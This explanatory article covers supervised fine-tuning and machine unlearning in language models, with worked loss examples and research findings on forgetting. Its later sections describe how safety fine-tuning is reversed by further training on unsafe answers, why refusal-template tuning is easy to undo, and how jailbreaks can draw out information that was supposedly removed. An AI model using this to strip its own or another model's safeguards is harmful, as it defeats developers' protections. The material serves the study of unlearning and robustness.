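# Supervised fine-tuning of language models for updating and unlearning knowledge

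## What supervised fine-tuning and unlearning are

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on selected text, raising the probability of particular answers to particular prompts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, change a model's style, and add or correct facts. Unlearning aims to make a model stop giving certain facts or reproducing certain texts while otherwise behaving as it did before. Many unlearning methods are SFT with unusual target answers or with the sign of the objective reversed. Researchers disagree about whether such training removes a fact from the model or only hides it.

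### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is often a single token, a rare surname several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

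Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the logits, so that the token which really comes next in a text gets a high probability. The penalty, or loss, for one token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero when the model is certain of the right token and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. SFT keeps this loss and changes the text. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

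$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. Many trainers divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers do not dominate.

Pretraining computes the loss on every token, whereas SFT for chat usually computes it only on the answer. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes the common method, in which the training code finds where the assistant's answer begins and gives every earlier position the label −100, which the loss function ignores. The model still uses these masked tokens as context when predicting each answer token, as the formulas in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) show. Prompt tokens can also be given partial weight; *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a small Turkish model, was trained with them weighted at 0.2.

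For facts, it matters a good deal whether the model is trained on answers alone or on whole documents. Training on a biography as a document teaches the model to predict the person's name, the birthplace and all the text between them. Training on the question "Where was this person born?" and its answer, with the question masked, teaches it to predict only the birthplace.

SFT also takes far less computation and data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors. For SFT, the team ran four trials in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, so a single run used roughly a hundredth of the processor time of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task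 Complexity* (2026) puts all the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family, including the SFT data, at 45 billion tokens, compared with 5.93 trillion for pretraining.

### One question, one training step

Suppose a user asks a model, "What year was the WHO founded?" The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose also that each year is one token, and that the model gives 1948 a probability of 0.7, 1949 a probability of 0.2, and all other answers combined a probability of 0.1.

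Now let a trainer use SFT to make the model answer 1949. The loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. Training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. For SFT the gradient is simply the prediction minus the target, a rule that Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use as the starting point of their analysis. The target puts all probability on 1949, so the gradient is

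$$(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.7,\ -0.8,\ 0.1)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 lowers the logit of 1948 by 0.7, raises that of 1949 by 0.8 and lowers the rest by 0.1. The increase for 1949 equals the total decrease for the others, which *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a flow of logits from all other tokens to the target. Multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to the change in its logit gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.09. Rescaled to sum to one, the new probabilities are about 0.39 for 1948, 0.50 for 1949 and 0.10 for the rest, so after one step the false answer is more probable than the true one.

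A trainer who only wants the model to stop saying 1948 can instead compute the loss for 1948 and move the logits to increase it, which is called gradient ascent. The gradient of that loss is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, and a step of size 1 along it leaves about 0.59 for 1948, 0.28 for 1949 and 0.13 for the rest. The true answer, 1948, is now less likely, but the trainer has not specified a replacement. Most of the lost probability went to 1949 only because it was already the second most likely answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger when the suppressed answer is already unlikely. In that case, other unlikely answers also lose probability, and the most likely answer gains it.

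So training toward 1949 sets the new answer, while training away from 1948 leaves the model with whatever answer it had ranked next. The SFT gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of 1949 approaches one, because the prediction then matches the target. In gradient ascent, by contrast, the push against the logit for 1948 grows toward its full size of 1 as that answer's probability approaches zero. The push therefore continues even when the answer is already very unlikely, which is one reason long runs of gradient ascent ruin a model's text.

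The example leaves out that real training changes weights, and the same weights produce the logits for every other question. In the analysis of Huang and colleagues, the error on a training example affects the logits of another prompt through a kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly the two prompts' logits depend on the weights in the same way. A training step on the founding of the WHO may therefore shift the model's answer about another UN agency. Much of the design of unlearning methods is aimed at limiting this side effect.

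### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out the construction: for a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the update is a product of two thin matrices,

$$\Delta W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}$$

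with the rank $r$ much smaller than $m$ or $n$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in its place, or 0.8 percent as many.

A model can still learn new facts from a small update. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares LoRA with full training on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, using questions about events before and after the model's training cutoff. LoRA scored slightly below full training at the lowest ranks and matched or slightly exceeded it at higher ranks.

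LoRA's reputation for disturbing a model less than full fine-tuning does may largely reflect a difference in how much the two methods learn. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in which both learned about the same amount. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, full fine-tuning gained 191 correct answers and lost 264 that the model had previously got right, while LoRA gained 193 and lost 286. The comparison covers one small model at one LoRA rank, but it is a reason not to assume that LoRA in itself prevents forgetting.

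### Distillation

SFT names one correct token at each position. Distillation supplies a whole distribution instead: a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a student model trains to match those probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's distribution $q$ to the teacher's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

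It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

The teacher for unlearning can be derived from the original model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, describes a method called UNDIAL that does this. It takes the original model's logits, subtracts a constant $\beta$ from the logit of the answer to forget, and trains the model on the resulting probabilities. In the WHO example, $\beta = 3$ turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The answer 1948 becomes unlikely, while 1949 stays twice as likely as the rest, as before. The KL divergence between this target and the original prediction is 0.78, and the gradient is again prediction minus target, here about $(0.60, -0.40, -0.20)$. Unlike gradient ascent, UNDIAL has an end point,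 because the gradient is zero once the student matches the teacher.

SFT is the limiting case of the same idea. If the teacher assigns probability 1 to 1949, the other terms of the KL divergence are zero, which leaves $-\log q(1949)$, the SFT loss of 1.61.

### Why people change the weights

People want models to lose or replace facts for different reasons. Some facts go out of date after the training data ends. Some people have a legal right to have their personal data erased, for example under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Publishers and authors object to models that reproduce their books and articles. Developers worry about knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system.

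In a database, you could meet each of these requests by finding a row and deleting or editing it. But Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* that what a language model learned from one sentence is spread across billions of weights, mixed with everything else it learned.

A developer could leave the weights alone and put an instruction in the prompt ("do not discuss this person") or place a filter in front of the model. This is often sensible, and it may be the only option for a customer who reaches a model through another company's service. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) cite work in which prompting and filtering matched fine-tuning. They still doubt that such methods produce a genuinely unlearned model, since a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around restrictions, can bring the information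 back out. Dorna and colleagues add that prompt-based methods scale badly as deletion requests accumulate. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can also run it without the developer's prompt or filter. These problems explain why people try changing the weights, but they don't prove that doing so works any better.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two aims of unlearning. One is to remove the influence of particular data, as in copyright claims, and the other is to remove a capability regardless of which data produced it, as in safety work. A list of documents may fully define what to remove for a copyright claim, but for weapons knowledge any list is only a sample of what the model should lose.

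### Exact and approximate unlearning

For the influence of data there is a clear standard. Let $D$ be the training data, let the forget set $D_f$ be the part whose content the model should lose, and let the retain set $D_r$ be everything else. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure that turns data into weights, exact unlearning means running it again without the forget set:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{retrained}} = \mathcal{A}(D_r)$$

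Exact unlearning is expensive because it would incur most of the cost of training again for every new batch of requests. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 at 2.75 million dollars at market rates, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models.

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights and tries to produce a model that behaves like the retrained one. Stricter definitions require a statistical guarantee that the two models can't be told apart, but Prenkaj and colleagues consider such guarantees impractical for large language models. In practice, researchers check whether the model fails on the forget set and still performs well on the retain set and on general tests.

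Failing on the forget set is not quite the same as behaving like the retrained model, and the difference is easy to miss. Suppose the WHO's founding year appears in one encyclopedia article that a publisher wants out of the training data. Thousands of other pages give the same year, so a model retrained without the article would still answer 1948. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, turn this into a bound. If the retrained model would give a set of answers the probability $\rho$, and an unlearning method forces that probability down to $\alpha$ or less, with $\alpha$ below $\rho$, then the two models differ by at least

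$$\rho - \alpha$$

in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any set of answers. If the retrained model would still say 1948 with probability 0.3, and the method presses it down to 0.05, the unlearned model is off by at least 0.25, however thoroughly it seems to have forgotten. By the same reasoning, a refusal is the right result only where the retrained model would itself refuse.

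The importance of this objection depends on the purpose of the unlearning. It is serious for someone who promised to undo the influence of one text, but a developer who wants to stop a model from helping with toxins has little reason to care what the retrained model would have said.

### The forget loss

Most approximate methods that use fine-tuning fit one general objective, which Liu and colleagues present for the case of a chosen replacement answer and Prenkaj and colleagues write for any forget loss $\ell_f$:

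$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

This is the average forget loss plus $\lambda$ times the average retain loss. The retain loss $\ell$ is usually the ordinary SFT loss on examples that the model should keep answering as before, though some methods use a KL divergence to the original model instead. A larger $\lambda$ protects more of the other knowledge but may weaken forgetting. In practice the retain set is a sample, because it isn't feasible to train again on everything outside the forget set. The forget set doesn't have to come from the training data. A researcher may write questions about a topic or have a model generate them.

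The methods differ mainly in their forget loss. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for lowering the likelihood of the original text, for refusing and for giving a false answer. The teacher-based loss is the one used in UNDIAL. In the table, $y$ is the original answer, $r$ a refusal such as "I don't know", $\tilde{y}$ an invented answer and $p_{\mathrm{T}}$ the teacher's distribution at each token.

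| Choice | Forget loss | Relation to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the likelihood (gradient ascent) | $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ | The SFT loss with its sign reversed |
| Refuse (refusal tuning) | $-\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$ | SFT proper |
| Give a false answer (counterfactual tuning) | $-\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ | SFT proper |
| Copy a teacher (distillation) | $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{T}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$ | SFT with probabilities in place of a single target token |

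Refusal tuning and counterfactual tuning are ordinary SFT on data that contains the replacement answers. Counterfactual tuning can also use whole invented passages, in which case every token of the passage is a target, as in pretraining.

Likelihood-lowering methods include a gentler relative of gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO). Dorna and colleagues give its forget loss as

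$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $p_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a constant unrelated to UNDIAL's. Differentiating shows what the formula buys. If $R$ is the ratio of the new probability of the answer to the old one, NPO pushes against the answer with the strength of gradient ascent multiplied by $2R^\beta/(1+R^\beta)$. At the start $R$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. As the answer becomes unlikely, the multiplier falls toward zero. NPO still does not choose a replacement.

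Other methods train the model away from the original answer and toward a replacement at the same time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Unlearning researchers have used it with the original answer as the rejected one and either a refusal or an invented alternative as the preferred one. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, use a loss that starts with the SFT loss of a safe replacement answer, subtracts a weighted SFT loss of the original answer, and adds a weighted retain loss. One of their examples is a question about the profession of an invented author's father. The original answer is "civil engineer", and the replacement declines to give family details and offers to talk about literary themes. They train with LoRA and confine its updates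 to directions that the retained examples hardly use, because neither a well-chosen target nor a small number of trainable weights ensures that the model's other behavior stays the same.

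## Fine-tuning a model to behave differently

When SFT makes a model stop doing something, the old ability may be gone from the weights, or it may remain there while a small change redirects the output. You can't tell which from the model's answers alone. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this question using models small and artificial enough that the researchers knew what each one could do before fine-tuning.

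### Counting letters

The simplest of these models counts the letter a in a string. Tracr, a software library that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), produced it without any training. A second model, with about 3 million weights, learned to count letters in strings generated by a formal grammar. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting a or b. In the most relevant setting, 99.9 percent of the counting tasks in pretraining were to count a and 0.1 percent were to count b.

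The team then fine-tuned the models to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, they planted a shortcut by giving every string exactly one more b than a. A model can answer every example in such data correctly by counting a as before and adding one, without learning to count b. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

The trained model's results fit that description. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate scales the size of each step, and pretraining used 10⁻³), the model counted b correctly in every test string that kept the one-letter difference and in none of the strings that lacked it. On strings without the difference, its accuracy at counting a fell from 100 percent to 17.5 percent, so judging by its answers, it had mostly lost the old ability.

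To examine the model's internals, the team first scored each neuron by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, which estimates how much that loss would fall if the neuron were set to zero. When the model had been fine-tuned at a small learning rate, deleting the 5 to 15 highest-scoring neurons restored its ability to count a, while accuracy on b dropped. The team also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In most settings, the probes could still recover the count of a.

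The third test fine-tuned the model to count a again. It did so accurately within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if b had been rare. A model that had learned to count b but never a needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. So the very fast recoveries came from models that already had some training on the fine-tuning task before fine-tuning began. When b was rare, which is where the wrapper was clearest, the model needed only about a third fewer steps than the one that had never learned to count a.

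In one variant, which is close to counterfactual tuning, the model learned to answer the old question wrongly, giving the count of b whenever the prompt asked for a. Training it to answer correctly again was about as quick as before, and the probes still found the count of a.

Jain and colleagues repeated the exercise with a more realistic model of 91 million weights, trained on short children's stories. They tried to stop it from writing plot twists. In the strictest version, they removed all stories with twists and put the request for a twist in front of stories that had none. Afterwards, 12 percent of the stories the model wrote when asked for a twist contained one. Training on twist stories at the higher of two learning rates raised this to 56 percent after 30 steps and 69 percent after 300. A control model pretrained without twists also started at 12 percent, reached 31 and 44 percent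 at the same points, and caught up by 3,000 steps. These percentages are rough, because a classifier with 92 percent accuracy judged the stories and nearly all the reported figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very few stories per measurement.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* provides some support from a task that was not constructed for the purpose. It examines entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to the things a text mentions. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this because fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism that the original model already had.

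### Can SFT remove an ability?

SFT can remove or distort a model's existing capabilities, as examples in the appendix of Jain and colleagues show. When they fine-tuned the Tracr model at their largest learning rate, 0.1, further training did not revive its ability to count a's. Another Tracr model, built to find the fifth-largest letter in a string, first sorts the letters and then picks one. Fine-tuning it at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 distorted the sorting step, and only 0.0001 left it intact.

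The claim also covers only fine-tuning at learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. This limit matters because SFT and pretraining use the same loss, so SFT with enough steps, and large enough ones, can overwrite anything the model learned in pretraining.

The choice of task may also have helped the old ability survive. In the strings with the shortcut, the model needed the count of a to get the count of b, so the old ability remained useful during training. Old facts about a person aren't useful in this way when a model is trained to say "I don't know" about that person. But this training also creates little pressure to erase them, since the SFT gradient shrinks to zero once the refusal is probable. The experiments can't settle which effect matters more for facts, because counting is a procedure that a model applies to any string, whereas the founding year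 of the WHO is a single association. They do show that a model can stop giving an answer while the means of producing it remain in the weights, so a changed answer is poor evidence of removal.

### Style from a thousand examples

*LIMA* (2023) introduced a related claim about chat assistants, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The LIMA team fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, which they took from community forums or wrote themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared one style. According to an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), people in a controlled study rated LIMA's answers as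 equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

A thousand examples cannot contain the facts needed for a wide range of questions, so most of the knowledge in LIMA's answers must have come from pretraining. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports part of the rest of LIMA's claim, finding that much of what alignment changes is stylistic tokens and the structure of answers. It also criticizes earlier studies for showing only that superficial methods can partly align a model, without measuring how much of alignment is superficial.

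Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" never had precise definitions, so supporters and critics argued past each other. It proposes measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. A few kilobytes can be enough for a pretrained model, and post-training sharply reduces the amount needed.

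LIMA's claim concerns small datasets designed to teach a manner of answering, so it doesn't rule out using SFT to teach facts. The next section covers training on datasets filled with new facts, including which layers learn format and which learn facts.

### Why training on a new task damages old ones

SFT changes more than style, since fine-tuning a model on one task often lowers its scores on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each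 method and compared the best trade-offs. RL left scores on the unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with substantial losses on those benchmarks. The same trade-off appeared in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

What predicted the damage was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers, as measured by

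$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{orig}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ runs over prompts from the new task. No data from the old tasks enters the formula.

Testing this properly required hundreds of runs, so the team used a small image classifier. They first trained it jointly to recognize items of clothing and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tracked its accuracy on clothing.

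This task has many equally good solutions, and some can be much further from the original model than others. Suppose that, given an even digit, the original assigns a probability of 0.18 to each even digit and 0.1 to all odd digits together. One fine-tuned model lowers the odd total to 0.01 and raises each even digit to 0.198, which gives a KL divergence from the original of 0.14. Another, trained on labels that were 0 for every even digit, assigns 0.95 to 0, 0.01 to each other even digit and 0.01 to the odd digits together. Both models are right 99 percent of the time, but the second has a divergence of 2.01.

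In the classifier, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and RL, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent. In the most convincing test, SFT used the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and it caused less forgetting than RL. SFT therefore need not cause more forgetting than RL, provided the target answers are close to the original model's own outputs.

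RL has this advantage because it trains on answers the model already produces. It also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers, but that mattered little. A version of RL that used only correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while a method that trained on fixed answers and lowered the probability of wrong ones behaved like SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity measure where 1 means unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. A thin wrapper around otherwise unchanged abilities, as in the counting models, would be unlikely to alter representations of unrelated text this much, so that explanation does not fit every case of SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and they have not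 tested the relation in the largest models.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that SFT forgets more than RL, and attributes this to the shape of the original distribution. In simulations with bell curves, SFT could forget less when the original distribution had a single peak, but RL preserved old behavior better when it had several, which is arguably closer to a language model.

The relation would be a problem for unlearning if it also holds there. A trainer can pick targets close to the original model when many answers are acceptable, but unlearning is meant to move the model away from an answer to which it gives high probability. Lowering the probability of 1948 from 0.7 to 0.01 requires a KL divergence of at least 2.6 on that question, whichever replacement the trainer chooses.

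### Learning from the model's own answers

In a follow-up, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use SFT's example answers without training the model to copy them. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a question, an example answer and an instruction to write its own response. The other copy, the student, gets only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at each position of that answer. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves along with the student.

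The method depends on a teacher that is accurate and stays close to the original model. On the tool task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42 percent of the problems on its own and all of them when shown the example answers. The teacher's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

The scores below are percentages, measured after training on chemistry questions. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

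| Model | Chemistry (new) | MMLU | IFEval | Average of six old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 64.6 | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 70.7 | 66.8 | 64.5 |

More than half of SFT's drop in the benchmark average comes from IFEval. MMLU fell by seven points, a real but much smaller loss. A benchmark average can therefore make a model seem to have lost a lot of knowledge when it has mainly stopped following formatting instructions.

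The team also tested fine-tuning on new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The original model answered none of the questions correctly. It answered 80 percent correctly after SFT on question-answer pairs and 89 percent after self-distillation. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80 percent and self-distillation 98. Both results show that fine-tuning can add knowledge, which you would not expect from LIMA's hypothesis if you read it as a claim about all SFT.

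Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which could not use the examples in its prompt well enough. The student sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although the student's own prompt included no such text. The method also worked poorly for large changes in how the model writes, such as making it reason step by step. That could be a problem for unlearning, where the trainer wants a large change on the forget set.

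### Why fine-tuned behavior reverses

The counting models recovered an old ability when they were trained toward it again. Huang and colleagues offer a theory of such reversals. They analyze how one step of SFT changes the probability $s$ that a model gives a desired kind of answer, such as a safe one. As in the WHO example, the SFT gradient is the prediction minus the target. The target term moves the model toward the new data, an effect they call the driving force. The prediction term lowers the probability of the model's current outputs, an effect they call the rebound force.

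In the simplest case, where each token's logit moves by the same amount on the test prompt as on the training prompt, the rebound force is

$$F_{\mathrm{rebound}} = -s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among the model's desired answers and $b_i$ is its probability among the undesired ones. Suppose a model gives desired answers 90 percent of the time and its undesired answers are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If every desired answer opens with the same token, the force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If the desired answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is only $-0.08$. The theory predicts that behavior learned from narrow, repetitive data reverses more easily, and that reversal works in both directions, since the sign flips when undesired answers dominate.

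To check this, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters toward a behavior and then away from it. Models trained to answer safely quickly lost the behavior when trained on unsafe answers, however long the first stage had lasted, and models trained on harmful answers recovered just as readily when trained on benign ones. When the team varied the diversity of the safety data, models trained on a fixed refusal template lost their safety fastest, even when the second stage used instructions unrelated to safety. Refusal tuning may therefore be easy to undo, because its target answers are often very similar.

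The theory also predicts that earlier training leaves a trace that does not show in the model's answers. The team trained models toward a behavior, trained them back until their scores roughly matched the starting level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behavior.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss surface to analyze how fine-tuning makes a model less safe. Under its assumptions, the damage early in fine-tuning grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by sixteen. That could explain why a model seems to stay safe for a while and then fails suddenly.

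Huang and colleagues restrict their theory to SFT on limited data, during which the kernel that links one prompt's logits to another's stays roughly stable. They could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments test only whether behavior changes in the predicted direction. They suggest that the theory may also explain why unlearned facts return after harmless fine-tuning. But their experiments on safety, misalignment and sentiment all reverse behavior installed by an earlier round of fine-tuning, whereas a fact learned in pretraining may appear in thousands of documents.

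## Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know

Most SFT datasets contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, often by accident, because whoever writes the example answers draws on their own knowledge. A model trained on these facts for long enough learns them, but it also starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. This loss is called factual forgetting, though many papers count it as hallucination, a broader term for fluent false statements. It matters for unlearning because training a model to give new answers about a few subjects may damage what it knows about similar ones.

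### Sorting questions by what a model knows

There is no list of the facts a model learned in pretraining, so researchers have to question the model to find out what it knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) did this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from database entries, such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question ten times, putting a different set of four worked examples before it each time. They recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at random from its predictions, then used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

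| Group | Most probable answer | Random draws | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
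| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the others. Up to that point the Unknown examples did almost no harm. The harm came later, as the model learned them, and a linear formula describes it well:

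$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the dataset is known and half is Unknown, learning the known half adds 3.65 points and learning the Unknown half subtracts 4.15. The measured fall for such a dataset was 4.2 points, from 43.0 percent at the best epoch to 38.8 percent at the fiftieth.

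These averages understate the damage, because the test set includes many questions that the model could never answer correctly. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6 percent of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best epoch and 55.8 percent after 50 epochs. A model trained only on HighlyKnown examples still answered 98.4 percent of those questions correctly after 50 epochs.

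Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was probably learning to answer even when it did not know the answer. When they replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8 percent from the best epoch to the last. However, the model answered only 59 percent of the questions at the best epoch and 56 percent at the last. It therefore answered 36 and then 34 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 38.8 percent for the model damaged by ordinary SFT.

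### Format first, then facts

Gekhman's team tested only one model, partly because sorting the questions took more than 15 million model calls. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with a cleaner design in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, of four kinds: the country of a place, the capital of a country, and the language and country of origin of a creative work. The training set had 8,000 questions from each group. They held out further HighlyKnown questions from training and used accuracy on these to measure how much the model retains. The main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and they checked the results on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

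The model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two epochs. At that point, accuracy was nearly perfect on the known training facts and peaked at 93 percent on the held-out facts. As the model learned the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, and it stopped falling once the model had learned them. Held-out accuracy stayed near 96 percent when the training data contained no unknown facts. The two larger models ended at 85 to 86 percent with the unknown facts and at 95 to 97 percent without them.

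Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the small model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64 to 43 percent. WeaklyKnown questions were an exception. Training on known facts alone cut accuracy on them from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent, while training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at 14 percent.

Each transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to the place where the answer should appear. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, and many researchers regard it as the main store of facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part while freezing the other. The table gives the small model's share of correct answers.

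| Weights trained | Unknown facts | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

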